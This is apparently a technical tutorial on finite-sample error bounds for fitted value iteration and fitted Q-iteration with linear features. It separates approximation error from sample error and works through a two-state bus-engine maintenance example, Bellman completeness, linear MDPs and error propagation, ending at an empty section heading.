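# Approximation Error and Sample Error in Finite-Sample Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Features

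## Value functions, linear features and the two sources of regression error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose a sequence of actions to maximize total reward. Many of its methods rely on a value function, which gives the total reward expected from each situation onward. When there are too many situations to list in a table, practitioners fit the value function to data. Fitted value iteration (FVI), one of the simplest ways to do this, starts with a rough value function, uses it to compute somewhat better values at a sample of situations, fits a new function to those values by regression, and repeats the process with the new function.

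The fitted value function can be wrong for two reasons. Sample error arises because the regression uses a finite random batch, and it shrinks with more data. If the features, the numbers by which the function describes each situation, cannot express the true values, there is also approximation error, which more data does not remove. It matters in practice which error dominates, because adding features, the usual way to reduce approximation error, gives the regression more weights to estimate and so raises the sample error.

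### A decision problem with two states

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a reward for each state and action, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing else about the past affects what happens next. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. Each period, a maintenance manager observes whether a bus engine has low or high mileage and either keeps or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and the engine moves to high mileage with probability one half. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and the engine stays at high mileage. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 in either state and results in a low-mileage engine.

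A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number below 1; here γ = 0.9. The value Vπ(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s under policy π. The action value Qπ(s,a) is the same sum when the first action is a and π chooses all later actions. V* and Q* are the state and action values under the best policy. In the engine example, the best policy is to keep the engine at low mileage and replace it at high mileage, which gives V* = 5.34 at low mileage and 4.31 at high. If no reward exceeds Rmax in absolute value, no value exceeds Vmax = Rmax/(1−γ) in absolute value, which is 10 here.

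A greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates are action values, they can be compared directly. If they are state values, the rewards and transitions are also needed to look one step ahead. At high mileage, replacing is worth 4.31 and keeping 4.08, so an error of 0.25 in either value can flip the greedy choice. At low mileage the margin is 1.03, so an error of that size would not change the choice.

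The Bellman operator T turns one value function into another by looking one step ahead:

(TV)(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the random next state after action a in state s. Applied to a function that is zero everywhere, T returns the best immediate reward in each state, which is 1 at low mileage and 0.2 at high. Applied to V*, it returns V*. For action values the maximum sits inside the average: (TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]. The operator Tπ, for a given policy, puts that policy's own action where T has the maximum.

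What makes T useful is that it is a γ-contraction in the maximum norm ‖·‖∞, the largest absolute difference at any state:

‖TV − TV′‖∞ ≤ γ ‖V − V′‖∞.

If two functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their discounted averages over next states differ by at most γε, and taking the best action cannot increase that difference. Repeated application of the Bellman operator therefore converges to V* at a geometric rate. For the engine, fifty exact rounds starting from zero leave an error below 0.03. Running too few rounds is thus a third possible source of error, but more rounds reduce it with little extra computation.

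### Linear classes and the data-weighted norm

A linear class F with d features contains every function of the form

f(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s),

where the φ's are fixed in advance and the w's are the weights that regression chooses. For action values the features take both state and action as input. The function is linear in the weights only; the features themselves can be as crooked as one likes.

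Three such classes are useful for the engine. The constant class has one feature, equal to 1 in both states. The proportional class also has one, equal to 1.24 at low mileage and 1 at high mileage, and it contains V* exactly because 5.34 is 1.24 times 4.31. The table class has one feature per state and can represent any value function on the two states.

Least-squares regression controls the average squared error under the distribution μ that the data come from, not the maximum norm of the error. The corresponding norm is the data-weighted L2 norm, ‖g‖₂,μ = √E[g(s)²] with s drawn from μ. If 99% of the data show low-mileage engines and the fit there is perfect, an error of 1 at high mileage makes this norm only 0.1. The Bellman operator contracts in the maximum norm, so much of the theory of FVI deals with the mismatch between the two norms.

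### Three procedures

Most later work builds on the analysis by Munos and Szepesvári (2008) in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*. With squared loss, their version of FVI starts from some V₀ in F and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw n states from μ.
2. At each of these states, simulate every action M times, and average the reward plus γ times the current estimate at the next state.
3. Take the largest of these averages as the state's target.
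4. Fit a function in F to the targets by least squares. This is the next estimate.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there have been K rounds, then act greedily.

Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) learns action values from a fixed set of records (s, a, r, s′). Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) named the method in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. They used regression trees, but FQI can use any regression method.

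1. Set Q₀ to zero everywhere.
2. For each record compute the target r + γ maxₐ′ Qₖ₋₁(s′,a′).
3. Regress the targets on the pairs (s,a) within F to obtain Qₖ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds, then in each state pick the action with the largest value.

Each round of regression uses the same inputs and updates only the outputs. The first round estimates the expected immediate reward, and each later round extends the horizon by one step.

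Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates the value of a fixed policy. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proposed it in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* to check whether a policy meets safety or cost limits before running it.

1. Take the policy π and any starting function Q₀ in F.
2. For each record compute the target r + γ Qₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′)).
3. Regress the targets on (s,a) within F to obtain Qₖ.
4. After K rounds, read off Q_K(s, π(s)) as the estimated value of π from state s.

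The only change from FQI is in step 2, where the policy's own action replaces the best one.

FVI as set out here needs a simulator, often called a generative model, that returns a reward and a next state for any chosen state and action. Step 2 tries every action from the same state, but each record in a fixed batch shows the outcome of only one action. FQI can use such a batch because its maximum is over estimated values at the next state, which are available for every action. FQI targets are also correct on average. An FVI target is the largest of several noisy averages, which tends to be too high, as Munos and Szepesvári point out, so their method needs a large M as well as a large n.

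A simulator can also draw two independent next states from the same state and action, which a batch with one next state per record cannot provide. With two draws, one can search F directly for the function that agrees best with its own targets, without iterating. With only one, this search is biased. For example, the true Q* assigns 5.34 to keeping a low-mileage engine, but the target from a single record is 5.81 or 4.88, depending on where the engine ends up. The squared gap is 0.22 every time because the transition is random, even though Q* satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. In ordinary regression such noise is harmless because it is the same for every candidate function, but here its size depends on the candidate, as Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. FQI and FQE avoid this bias by holding the previous estimate fixed while they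 fit the new one.

Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes between batches of state-action pairs drawn independently from a fixed distribution and batches of whole trajectories from some policy. Many proofs make the convenient assumption of independent draws, but real logs usually contain trajectories.

### How the error of one regression splits

Suppose the target function g is fixed, and the n observations equal g plus independent noise with variance σ². For least squares on d linearly independent features, with the error averaged over the sampled inputs,

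E‖f̂ − g‖² = min ‖f − g‖² + σ²d/n,

where f̂ is the fitted function and the minimum runs over all f in F. The minimum is the squared bias, or approximation error: the distance from g to the best function in the class. It does not contain n. The last term is the variance, or sample error, and it falls as the batch grows and rises with the number of features. With 10 features and 1,000 samples it is one hundredth of the noise variance. With 100 features it takes 10,000 samples to get back to the same figure.

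The bounds for FVI have the same two ingredients, though the exact rates differ. Munos and Szepesvári measure the richness of a class by its metric entropy, roughly the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class at the sampled points. For linear classes with bounded weights, they bound the metric entropy by a quantity proportional to d.

The engine example can isolate sample error. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the class can express any action values, so there is no approximation error. Suppose the batch contains four records of keeping a low-mileage engine, and the engine moved to high mileage in three of them. The true probability of that move is one half, so a batch like this occurs with probability one quarter. Nothing else in the problem is random. FQI with these features solves exactly the MDP defined by the batch frequencies,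 in which a low-mileage engine moves to high mileage with probability three quarters, and it estimates the value at low mileage as 3.96 instead of 5.34. With 400 such records, the observed share typically differs from one half by 0.025 and the estimated value is off by about 0.16, roughly a tenth of the error with four records.

### A target that moves

In FVI the target function changes each round. Round k fits TVₖ₋₁, the Bellman image of the previous estimate, which already contains regression error. With the constant class, ordinary regression of V* with equal weight on the two states would give 4.83, but FVI converges to 6 even with unlimited data. If the current estimate is c in both states, T returns 1 + 0.9c at low mileage and 0.2 + 0.9c at high mileage, so the best constant fit is 0.6 + 0.9c, and repeating this update leads to 6. If nine tenths of the data come from low-mileage engines,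 the estimates converge to 9.2, far above the true value of either state.

Because the values are equal in every state, replacing an engine appears to have no benefit, so the greedy policy never does it. This policy is worth 3.45 from low mileage and 2 from high mileage, when 5.34 and 4.31 are achievable. No amount of data would fix this, because the error comes from the features.

Realizability is the assumption that the class F contains the function being estimated: V* for FVI, Q* for FQI and Qπ for FQE. This is enough to make the approximation error zero in ordinary regression, but not in FVI. For example, suppose FVI starts from zero and uses the proportional class, which contains V*. The first target is 1 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, a ratio of five to one, while every function in the class has a ratio of 1.24 to one. The best fit with equal weights is 0.70 and 0.57, which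 differs from the target by 0.33 in the data-weighted norm.

To rule this out, every target along the way must lie in the class. Since the estimates depend on random data, nobody can list the targets in advance, and the usual assumption covers all of them at once. A class is Bellman complete if Tf belongs to F for every f in F. (For FQE the condition concerns Tπ.) *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) traces the assumption to Munos and Szepesvári, whose proof needed some control over how approximation error spreads from round to round. They did not ask for exact completeness. They measured the shortfall by the inherent Bellman error,

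sup min ‖f − Tg‖,

where the minimum runs over f in F and the supremum over g in F: take the function in the class whose Bellman image is hardest to fit, and record how far the best fit falls short. Completeness makes this zero. The terminology can trip a reader up, because, as *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns, some papers use "linear Bellman completeness" for a different condition, which concerns the operators Tπ for a whole set of policies.

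For the engine, with equal weight on the two states and all values held between 0 and 10, the three classes compare as follows.

| Class | Distance from V* to the best fit | Inherent Bellman error | Where FVI settles with unlimited data (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.52 | 0.40 | 6.00, 6.00 |
| Proportional | 0 | 0.63 | 5.34, 4.31 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 5.34, 4.31 |

The proportional class has the larger inherent Bellman error of the two one-feature classes, yet FVI reaches the true values with it. A positive inherent Bellman error therefore does not prove that FVI will fail, because it is a worst case over the class and a run may never go near the worst function. But it does remove the guarantee that FVI will succeed. In 1996, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a problem in which a single feature expresses the true values exactly and the iteration still diverges with unlimited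 data.

Completeness is a stronger condition than realizability, and for a finite class it implies realizability, as Chen and Jiang (2019) show in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Applying T repeatedly to any member of the class produces a sequence of functions that stays in the class and converges to the true value function. A convergent sequence in a finite class must have its limit in the class, so the true value function is a member.

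Completeness is also harder to arrange than realizability, because adding functions to a class can destroy completeness but never realizability. The class that contains only V* is complete, since TV* = V*. If the zero function is added, completeness requires the class to contain its image under T as well, which has values 1 and 0.2, and it does not. In ordinary regression, a richer class improves the best available fit or leaves it unchanged, but in FVI it can make the fit worse, because each new function adds a target that the class has to fit.

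Whether completeness is necessary depends on the data. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) does without it when the values of every policy are linear in the features and the batch consists of whole trajectories with good coverage. Its proof alters the MDP slightly so that completeness holds. Chen and Jiang likewise note that some algorithms can succeed with realizability as the only condition on the class if they can draw repeatedly from the same state, which requires a simulator. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) calls completeness "seemingly strong" but treats it as fundamental, citing an earlier proof that the number of samples cannot stay polynomial without it. Given these exceptions, that is too broad as a general rule, but completeness remains the standard assumption for FQI on a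 fixed batch of separate records.

### Linear MDPs

The standard case in which a linear class is complete is the linear MDP. In the definition of Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the features:

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ(s′),

with an unknown vector θ and an unknown vector ψ(s′) for every next state. Completeness follows in one line. For any function f of state and action,

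(Tf)(s,a) = φ(s,a)·[θ + γ Σ ψ(s′) maxₐ′ f(s′,a′)],

where the sum runs over next states. The bracket does not depend on s or a. It is a vector of d weights, so Tf is linear in the features. The function f did not even have to be in the class. The same argument with Tπ shows that the action values of every policy are linear in the features, which makes all of them realizable.

Any MDP with finitely many states and actions is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature, but then d equals the number of pairs, so the features do not make the problem smaller. The engine needs only three features for its four pairs: one for keeping at low mileage, one for keeping at high mileage, and one for replacing, since replacement has the same cost and result in both states. The weights of Q* on these features are 5.34, 4.08 and 4.31. A large problem may have a small d, even with millions of states,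 if many pairs have the same costs and transitions or mix a few basic patterns of them. The vectors ψ(s′) are unknown and there is one for every state, so even with small d the assumption leaves much about the transitions unspecified.

Linearity of the MDP is a strong assumption, stronger than completeness requires. It makes the expected value of every function of the next state linear in the features, whereas completeness needs this only for functions obtained by maximising a member of the class over actions. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) gives an example with two features in which the inherent Bellman error is zero and the MDP is not linear. According to Che, neither completeness nor the ability to express the value of every policy implies the other. In a linear MDP with the right features both hold, the approximation error of every regression is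 zero, and any error remaining after enough rounds is sample error.

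## Proofs for one iteration: how the error of a single regression divides

In one round of FVI or FQI, a regression estimates the Bellman image Tf of the previous estimate f from noisy targets. If f does not depend on the data, this is an ordinary regression problem, and for linear features a few lines of algebra split the error exactly into approximation error and sample error. Proofs for FVI itself must account for random inputs, targets that are too high on average, and an f that was computed from the same batch, each of which weakens the bound or lengthens the proof.

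### Linear least squares at fixed inputs

Let g be the vector of values of Tf at n fixed inputs. The targets are y = g + e, where the entries of e are independent with mean zero and variance σ². In FQI this noise comes from the random reward and next state.

A linear class with d linearly independent features can produce only some lists of n fitted values. These lists form a d-dimensional flat subspace, and least squares picks the point in it that is nearest to y. Call this projection Π. Because Π is linear,

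Πy − g = (Πg − g) + Πe.

The term in brackets is the part of g that the features cannot express, and it is perpendicular to the subspace. The last term lies inside the subspace. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up. The noise has an expected squared length of nσ² spread evenly over n dimensions, and the projection keeps d of them, so the expected squared length of Πe is σ²d. Dividing by n gives the formula stated earlier for a single regression:

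E[(1/n)‖Πy − g‖²] = (1/n)‖Πg − g‖² + σ²d/n.

The first term is the squared distance from Tf to its projection on the features. *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) gives σ²d/n as the closed-form guarantee for fixed inputs. If the noise variance differs between inputs, as it usually does in FQI, the formula becomes an upper bound, where σ² is the largest variance.

Suppose there are 20 features, σ = 1, and the projection of Tf differs from Tf by 0.05 in the data-weighted norm. The squared approximation error is 0.0025. With 2,000 samples, the squared sample error is 0.01, and the total error is the square root of 0.0125, or about 0.11. With 200,000 samples, the squared sample error drops to 0.0001 and the total error to about 0.051. A hundred times as much data roughly halves the total error, and more data cannot bring it below 0.05. The two squared errors are equal at 8,000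 samples.

If 20 more features halved the gap to 0.025, the total error with 2,000 samples would rise to 0.14, because the extra weights would add more error than the better fit would remove. With 200,000 samples, the total error would fall to 0.029. The larger set of features gives a lower total error from about 10,700 samples.

### Random inputs

A learned value function has to be accurate at new draws from μ as well as at the inputs in the batch, but the formula for fixed inputs measures error only at the latter. Suppose high-mileage engines make up 1% of μ and each mileage has its own feature. With probability 0.37, a batch of 100 records contains no high-mileage engine. The weight for high mileage is then undetermined, but this does not affect the error at the sampled inputs.

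Even when every feature appears in the batch, the sample error is larger than σ²d/n, because the batch represents some feature directions less well than μ does. For Gaussian features and a target inside the class, the expected sample error is σ²d/(n − d − 1). With 20 features and 2,000 samples, the difference is negligible (0.0101σ² instead of 0.0100σ²), but with 40 samples the error is 1.05σ² instead of 0.5σ². For other distributions, the d/n rate requires conditions on how the features are spread, and bounded features and targets are not enough.

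The two errors also stop being cleanly separate. The best fit under μ leaves a misfit that is uncorrelated with the features over μ, but in a finite batch some correlation remains by chance and shifts the regression weights. The misfit therefore acts as additional noise. It adds roughly the squared gap times d/n to the squared error, or 0.000025 in the example with 2,000 samples. This is tiny, but it means that a class that cannot express Tf has some sample error even if rewards and transitions are deterministic.

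### Five inequalities from the fitted function to the Bellman image

Munos and Szepesvári bound the error of one round for random inputs and for any class whose functions stay between −Vmax and Vmax. Their Lemma 1 covers losses with any power p ≥ 1. With squared loss, p = 2, it reads as follows. Let V be a fixed function, let V′ be the function fitted to the targets computed from V, and let f* be the best fit to TV in F under μ. Then, if n and M are large enough,

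‖V′ − TV‖₂,μ ≤ ‖f* − TV‖₂,μ + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term on the right is the approximation error and ε is the sample error.

Because TV is unobserved, the regression uses only noisy targets Y at n sampled states. The proof relates V′ to f* through these targets. Let ‖·‖₂,n denote the same norm averaged over the sampled states instead of over μ.

1. ‖V′ − TV‖₂,μ ≤ ‖V′ − TV‖₂,n + ε/4
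2. ‖V′ − TV‖₂,n ≤ ‖V′ − Y‖₂,n + ε/4
3. ‖V′ − Y‖₂,n ≤ ‖f* − Y‖₂,n
4. ‖f* − Y‖₂,n ≤ ‖f* − TV‖₂,n + ε/4
5. ‖f* − TV‖₂,n ≤ ‖f* − TV‖₂,μ + ε/4

Only step 3 uses the regression. It holds because V′ has the smallest squared distance to the targets of any function in F, including f*. Step 2 replaces TV with the targets and step 4 reverses this, which adds little error if the targets are close to TV at the sampled states. The number M of simulated next states controls how close they are. Steps 1 and 5 exchange the average over μ for the average over the sample, and the error from this exchange depends on n. Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 involve chance, and each fails with probability at most δ/4.

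Step 1 is harder than step 5. For a function chosen in advance, such as f*, the sample average settles near the true average by the law of large numbers. But V′ was chosen because it does well on this particular sample, so its sample error is likely to be flattering. The standard solution is to show that the two averages are close for every function in F at once, which then includes V′. Pollard's inequality, from 1984, does this. For functions with values between 0 and B,

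P(largest gap between sample and true average > t) ≤ 8 E[N(t/8)] exp(−nt²/(128B²)).

Here N is a covering number, which takes the place of the number of functions in the class.

### Covering numbers and pseudo-dimension

If F had finitely many functions, one could bound the probability of a misleading sample for each and add these up. A linear class has infinitely many functions, but most of them are nearly the same at the sampled states. The covering number N(t) is the smallest number of reference functions such that every function in F is within t of one of them, on average over the sampled states. The required sample size n grows in proportion to log N(t), which is called the metric entropy.

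The pseudo-dimension of the class F gives a bound on the covering number that does not depend on the sample. It is the largest m for which there are m states, with a threshold value at each, such that functions in F produce all 2ᵐ patterns of "above" and "below" the thresholds. The class of constant functions has pseudo-dimension 1, because a constant can lie above or below one threshold, but with two thresholds it cannot lie below the lower one and above the higher one.

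In general, a linear class with d features has pseudo-dimension d. At any d + 1 states, the vectors of values that the class can produce span at most d dimensions, so some fixed weighted sum of the d + 1 values, with weights not all zero, is zero for every function in the class. This rules out at least one pattern of values above and below the thresholds, for any choice of thresholds. Munos and Szepesvári use d + 1 for linear classes, which does not change the rates.

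Haussler proved in 1995 that a class with values in [0, L] and pseudo-dimension D has a covering number of at most e(D + 1)(2eL/t)ᴰ. The logarithm of this bound grows in proportion to D, apart from a factor log(1/t). The number of features therefore appears in the numerator of the error bound for general classes, as it does in σ²d/n, but the derivation is very different.

The route is costly. Lemma 1 with squared loss requires

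n > 128 (8Vmax/ε)⁴ (log(1/δ) + log(32N₀)),

where N₀ is the covering number at a small radius. For the engine, with Vmax = 10 and a tolerated error of 1, this exceeds 18 billion states even if N₀ is 1, though the problem has only two states. The lemma is informative about how the error scales with n, d and ε, but nobody should use it to choose a batch size.

Part of the excess comes from the fourth power of 1/ε in the bound on n. Pollard's inequality applies to squared distances, so the proof has to convert a statement about squares into one about norms. It uses the fact that if two norms differ by ε/4, their squares differ by at least (ε/4)². This is accurate for norms near zero, but for norms near 1 the squares differ by about ε/2, which is much larger and easier to detect. The bound on n contains the inverse square of (ε/4)², so it grows as ε⁻⁴. The resulting bound on the error falls as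 n^(−1/4), whereas the exact calculation for fixed inputs gives n^(−1/2).

### Why FVI simulates several next states

In ordinary regression, an extra observation is more useful at a new input than at an old one. FVI with state values still has to sample repeatedly at each state, because its targets are too high on average and adding more states does not correct this.

Suppose two actions each pay 0 or 1 with equal probability and the process then ends. Both actions are worth 0.5, so the state is worth 0.5. With one simulated outcome per action, the larger of the two outcomes is 1 in three cases out of four, so the target averages 0.75. A regression over a million such states would estimate 0.75 very precisely. If each action's value is estimated by the average of 100 simulated outcomes, the target averages about 0.53. With M outcomes per action, the bias shrinks as 1/√M and does not depend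 on the number of states.

Steps 2 and 4 of the proof handle the bias by making all the simulated averages accurate. The larger of two averages cannot be further from the larger of the two true means than the worse of the averages is from its own mean. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a single average is off by more than ε/4, and adding up these chances over all n states and all actions gives the condition

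M > 8(Rmax + γVmax)²/ε² · (log(1/δ) + log(8n|A|)),

where |A| is the number of actions.

Since M grows as ε^(−2) and n as ε^(−2p), the number of samples per round grows as ε^(−(2p+2)), compared with ε^(−2p) for regression under the same method of proof. With squared loss (p = 2), these rates are ε^(−6) and ε^(−4), so halving the tolerated error multiplies the number of samples needed by 64 instead of 16. For a fixed budget per round, Munos and Szepesvári find that the best n grows as the two-thirds power of the budget and the best M as the one-third power, up to constants and logarithms. With a budget of a million and a pseudo-dimension of 21, the best n is about 27,600 states and the best M is about 36 next states for each action.

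Learning action values removes the problem because the maximum in an FQI target is over the previous estimate's values, which are already fixed, rather than over noisy averages. One next state per record is therefore enough. In the example with two actions, the regression estimates each action's value of 0.5 separately. The larger fitted value is still slightly too high on average because both contain error, but this excess disappears as the batch grows.

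Using action values requires a larger class, since each action needs its own function of the state. Munos and Szepesvári (2008) stated that the pseudo-dimension grows by a factor of |A|, and they suggested, but did not prove, that the change would restore the regression rate. In *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007) had already obtained an error of order n^(−1/4) with action values and a single trajectory of length n, for a method that alternates between evaluating and improving policies. Chen and Jiang later proved that for FQI on independent records, n of order ε⁻² is enough if the class is finite and Bellman complete.

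### One batch used in every round

The analysis so far has treated the previous estimate as fixed, which is true only in the first round. In later rounds, FQI computes its targets from an estimate fitted to the same records, so those targets are no longer correct on average.

The engine example shows how this happens with the earlier batch, in which three of the four low-mileage engines moved to high mileage. With a feature for each state-action pair, the first round estimates the immediate rewards, and the second estimates the value of keeping a low-mileage engine at 1.36. The share of moves to high mileage in the batch can be inferred from this value, since a share of one half would have given 1.54. In the third round, the average target for this pair is 1.58, while the Bellman image of the second estimate is 1.79. Given the second estimate, this gap is fixed, whereas with new records it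 would have averaged zero.

In the proof of Lemma 1, the problem arises in steps 1 and 5, which apply Pollard's inequality to the class of differences f − TV. For a fixed V, this class is F shifted by a fixed function, so it has the same covering numbers as F. But the shift depends on the batch if V does.

One can avoid this by using new data in each round or by splitting a fixed batch into K parts, one per round. When the horizon is long, splitting makes each regression much less accurate because it leaves few records per round. With a discount of 0.99, reducing the starting function's error to 1% of its initial size takes 459 rounds, so a batch of 200,000 records leaves 436 per round. In the example with 20 features and a gap of 0.05, this raises the error of one regression from 0.051 to 0.22.

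Lemma 2 of Munos and Szepesvári instead proves the bound for all possible previous estimates at once. V is always a member of F, so it is enough to control the differences f − Tg for every pair f and g in F. The chain of five inequalities stays the same, but n now depends on the covering number of the set of these differences. The simulated averages must be accurate for every candidate V, so Pollard's inequality replaces Hoeffding's for them, and M also grows with the richness of F.

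For a finite class, there are |F|² pairs instead of |F| functions, so the logarithm of the count doubles. For linear classes with bounded weights, the argument uses the contraction property of T. If two weight vectors are close, their functions are close everywhere, and the Bellman images of those functions are even closer. A grid in the d-dimensional weight space therefore also covers the Bellman images, and the metric entropy of the differences remains proportional to d.

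Munos and Szepesvári compare the resulting bounds for a fixed total number of simulated samples. Reusing samples gives the better bound if the number of rounds exceeds the pseudo-dimension of the set of differences. Reuse would be the natural choice with 459 rounds and 20 features. With a discount of 0.9, 44 rounds achieve the same result, and the two bounds are close. Antos and colleagues find that reuse in their own method adds a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of iterations.

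The dependence is easy to overlook. In *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks*, Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out that Le and colleagues reuse the batch in every round of FQI and FQE, but assume in their proof that the targets have the Bellman image as their mean. The 2021 paper fixes this by again covering all targets as well as all fitted functions, which it calls a double uniform convergence argument. For the neural networks it studies, the resulting bound depends less favourably on ε than an earlier one that splits the data, and the paper recommends splitting when the horizon is short. For linear classes, the fix should worsen the bound only by constants and logarithms, since the set of possible targets is no richer than the d-dimensional set of weights that generates it.

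### Constants against rates

The bound of Le and colleagues requires n of order ε⁻², compared with ε⁻⁴ in Lemma 1, so its squared sample error is of order d/n up to logarithmic factors, as in the exact calculation. The tradeoff is that their bound multiplies the approximation error by 2.

Both features come from measuring a function by its excess loss, which is its mean squared distance to the targets minus that of the Bellman image. The noise in the targets cancels in this difference, leaving exactly the squared error that the proof needs to bound. The variance of the excess loss is also at most a constant times its mean, so the sample estimate hardly fluctuates for functions close to the Bellman image. This makes a small excess much easier to detect than Pollard's inequality suggests. The proof then takes three steps.

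1. For every function in F, the true excess is at most twice the sample excess plus ε²/2.
2. The fitted function has a sample excess no larger than that of the best fit f*.
3. The sample excess of f* is at most twice its true excess plus ε²/4.

Together they bound the squared error of the fitted function by four times the squared approximation error plus ε². Taking square roots reduces the coefficient from 4 to 2. Step 3 treats f* as a fixed function, so it is one of the places where reusing the batch requires the stronger argument.

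The factors of two in steps 1 and 3 are a choice. The inequality behind step 1 allows any relative deviation up to one half, and a smaller deviation brings the constant closer to 1 but requires more samples. Munos and Szepesvári had noted the same trade-off for regression, where sharper techniques give an error of order n^(−1/2) but put a constant above 1 on the approximation error.

The table applies the two bounds to 20 features, σ = 1 and a gap of 0.05. It uses only their rates, sets all other constants to 1 and omits logarithms. It also assumes action values, so M has no effect.

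| Samples | Exact error at fixed inputs | Gap + (d/n)^(1/4) | 2 × gap + (d/n)^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 200,000 | 0.051 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 20,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.082 | 0.10 |

The faster rate gives the better guarantee up to about 2.6 million samples. Beyond that, the factor of 2 dominates, and the bound stays at 0.10 however large the batch becomes. At fixed inputs, linear least squares has both the d/n rate and a constant of 1, so the factor of 2 in a single round comes from a proof method that must also work for curved and irregular classes.

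## Proofs for the whole algorithm: how errors accumulate into policy loss

In FVI, each regression's error enters the targets of every later round, and the final policy acts greedily on the last estimate. Proofs for the whole algorithm therefore track each error through the remaining rounds and then through the steps of the policy. The resulting bound multiplies a round's approximation error and sample error by the same factor, which depends on the discount and on how well the data cover the states that policies can reach.

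### The bound in the maximum norm

Let εₖ = TVₖ − Vₖ₊₁ be the error of the regression that turns Vₖ into Vₖ₊₁. It is a function with one value per state. If its absolute value never exceeds ε at any state, the contraction property gives

‖V* − Vₖ₊₁‖∞ ≤ γ‖V* − Vₖ‖∞ + ε.

Each round shrinks the old error by the factor γ and adds at most ε, so in the long run the value function is off by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ).

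The greedy policy contributes another factor of this kind. If V_K is off by at most E, the one-step lookahead misjudges each action by at most γE, so the chosen action is worse than the best one by at most 2γE. The policy may make such a choice at every step, which costs up to 2γE/(1−γ) in total. With E = ε/(1−γ), the loss of the final policy is at most

2γε/(1−γ)².

The multiplier is 180 for γ = 0.9 and 19,800 for γ = 0.99. Munos and Szepesvári call this bound unimprovable, meaning that no smaller multiplier holds for every problem, but it can be far too high for a particular problem. With the constant class in the engine example, each regression ends up off by 0.4 in both states, so the bound on the loss is 72, but the greedy policy loses 1.89 starting from low mileage and 2.31 starting from high mileage.

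A bigger difficulty is that least squares controls only the data-weighted norm, not ε. If the states are continuous, the error at a single state does not affect that norm.

FVI converges if it fits the targets with an averager, such as interpolation between grid points, instead of least squares. An averager predicts a weighted average of the targets, so it cannot enlarge the largest difference between two target functions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bounded the loss of the resulting policy by 4γ/(1−γ)² times the distance from V* to the nearest function that the averager reproduces exactly. This bound does not require completeness, but it does not cover ordinary linear regression.

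### Errors followed state by state

In 2003 Munos introduced a way to keep using least squares by tracking the error at each state separately and averaging only at the end. Let P* be the operator that replaces a function's value at each state with its expected value at the next state under the best policy. Let Pₖ be the same operator for πₖ, the greedy policy for Vₖ.

The Bellman operator is hard to work with because it contains a maximum, but two linear operators bracket the difference TV* − TVₖ:

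1. The best policy's action attains the maximum in TV*, but may fall short of it in TVₖ. Using that action in both gives TV* − TVₖ ≤ γP*(V* − Vₖ).
2. The action of πₖ attains the maximum in TVₖ, but may fall short of it in TV*. Using that action in both gives TV* − TVₖ ≥ γPₖ(V* − Vₖ).

Since V* − Vₖ₊₁ equals TV* − TVₖ + εₖ, it follows that

γPₖ(V* − Vₖ) + εₖ ≤ V* − Vₖ₊₁ ≤ γP*(V* − Vₖ) + εₖ.

The constant class shows how tight the bounds are. FVI settles at 6 in both states, so V* − Vₖ is −0.66 at low mileage and −1.69 at high mileage. The best policy and the greedy policy both keep a low-mileage engine, so both bounds equal the true difference of −0.66 there. At high mileage the best policy replaces the engine and the greedy policy keeps it, so the lower bound is −1.92 and the upper bound is −0.99, compared with the true difference of −1.69.

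Applying the two inequalities over and over expresses V* − V_K through the errors of all earlier rounds. The loss of the final policy then needs one more inequality:

V* − Vπ_K ≤ γ(P* − P_K)(V* − V_K) + γP_K(V* − Vπ_K).

The last term is the same loss one step later, so repeated substitution turns it into a sum over all future steps. After inserting the bounds on V* − V_K and taking absolute values, Munos and Szepesvári obtain

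V* − Vπ_K ≤ Σₘ γᵐ P_Kᵐ Σₖ γ^(K−k) [(P*)^(K−k) + P_K P_K₋₁ … Pₖ₊₁] |εₖ|,

where m runs over all steps from 0 and k over the rounds. There is also a term for the starting function, which is at most 4γ^(K+1)Vmax/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9 and Vmax = 10, it drops below 0.1 after 78 rounds.

If every |εₖ| is at most ε, the double sum is at most 2γε/(1−γ)², which is the old bound, so the state-by-state version is at least as tight. It also shows that an error counts only at states that the listed policies reach, and that older errors count less. For γ = 0.9, an error 22 rounds older than the latest one counts about a tenth as much.

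### The concentrability coefficient

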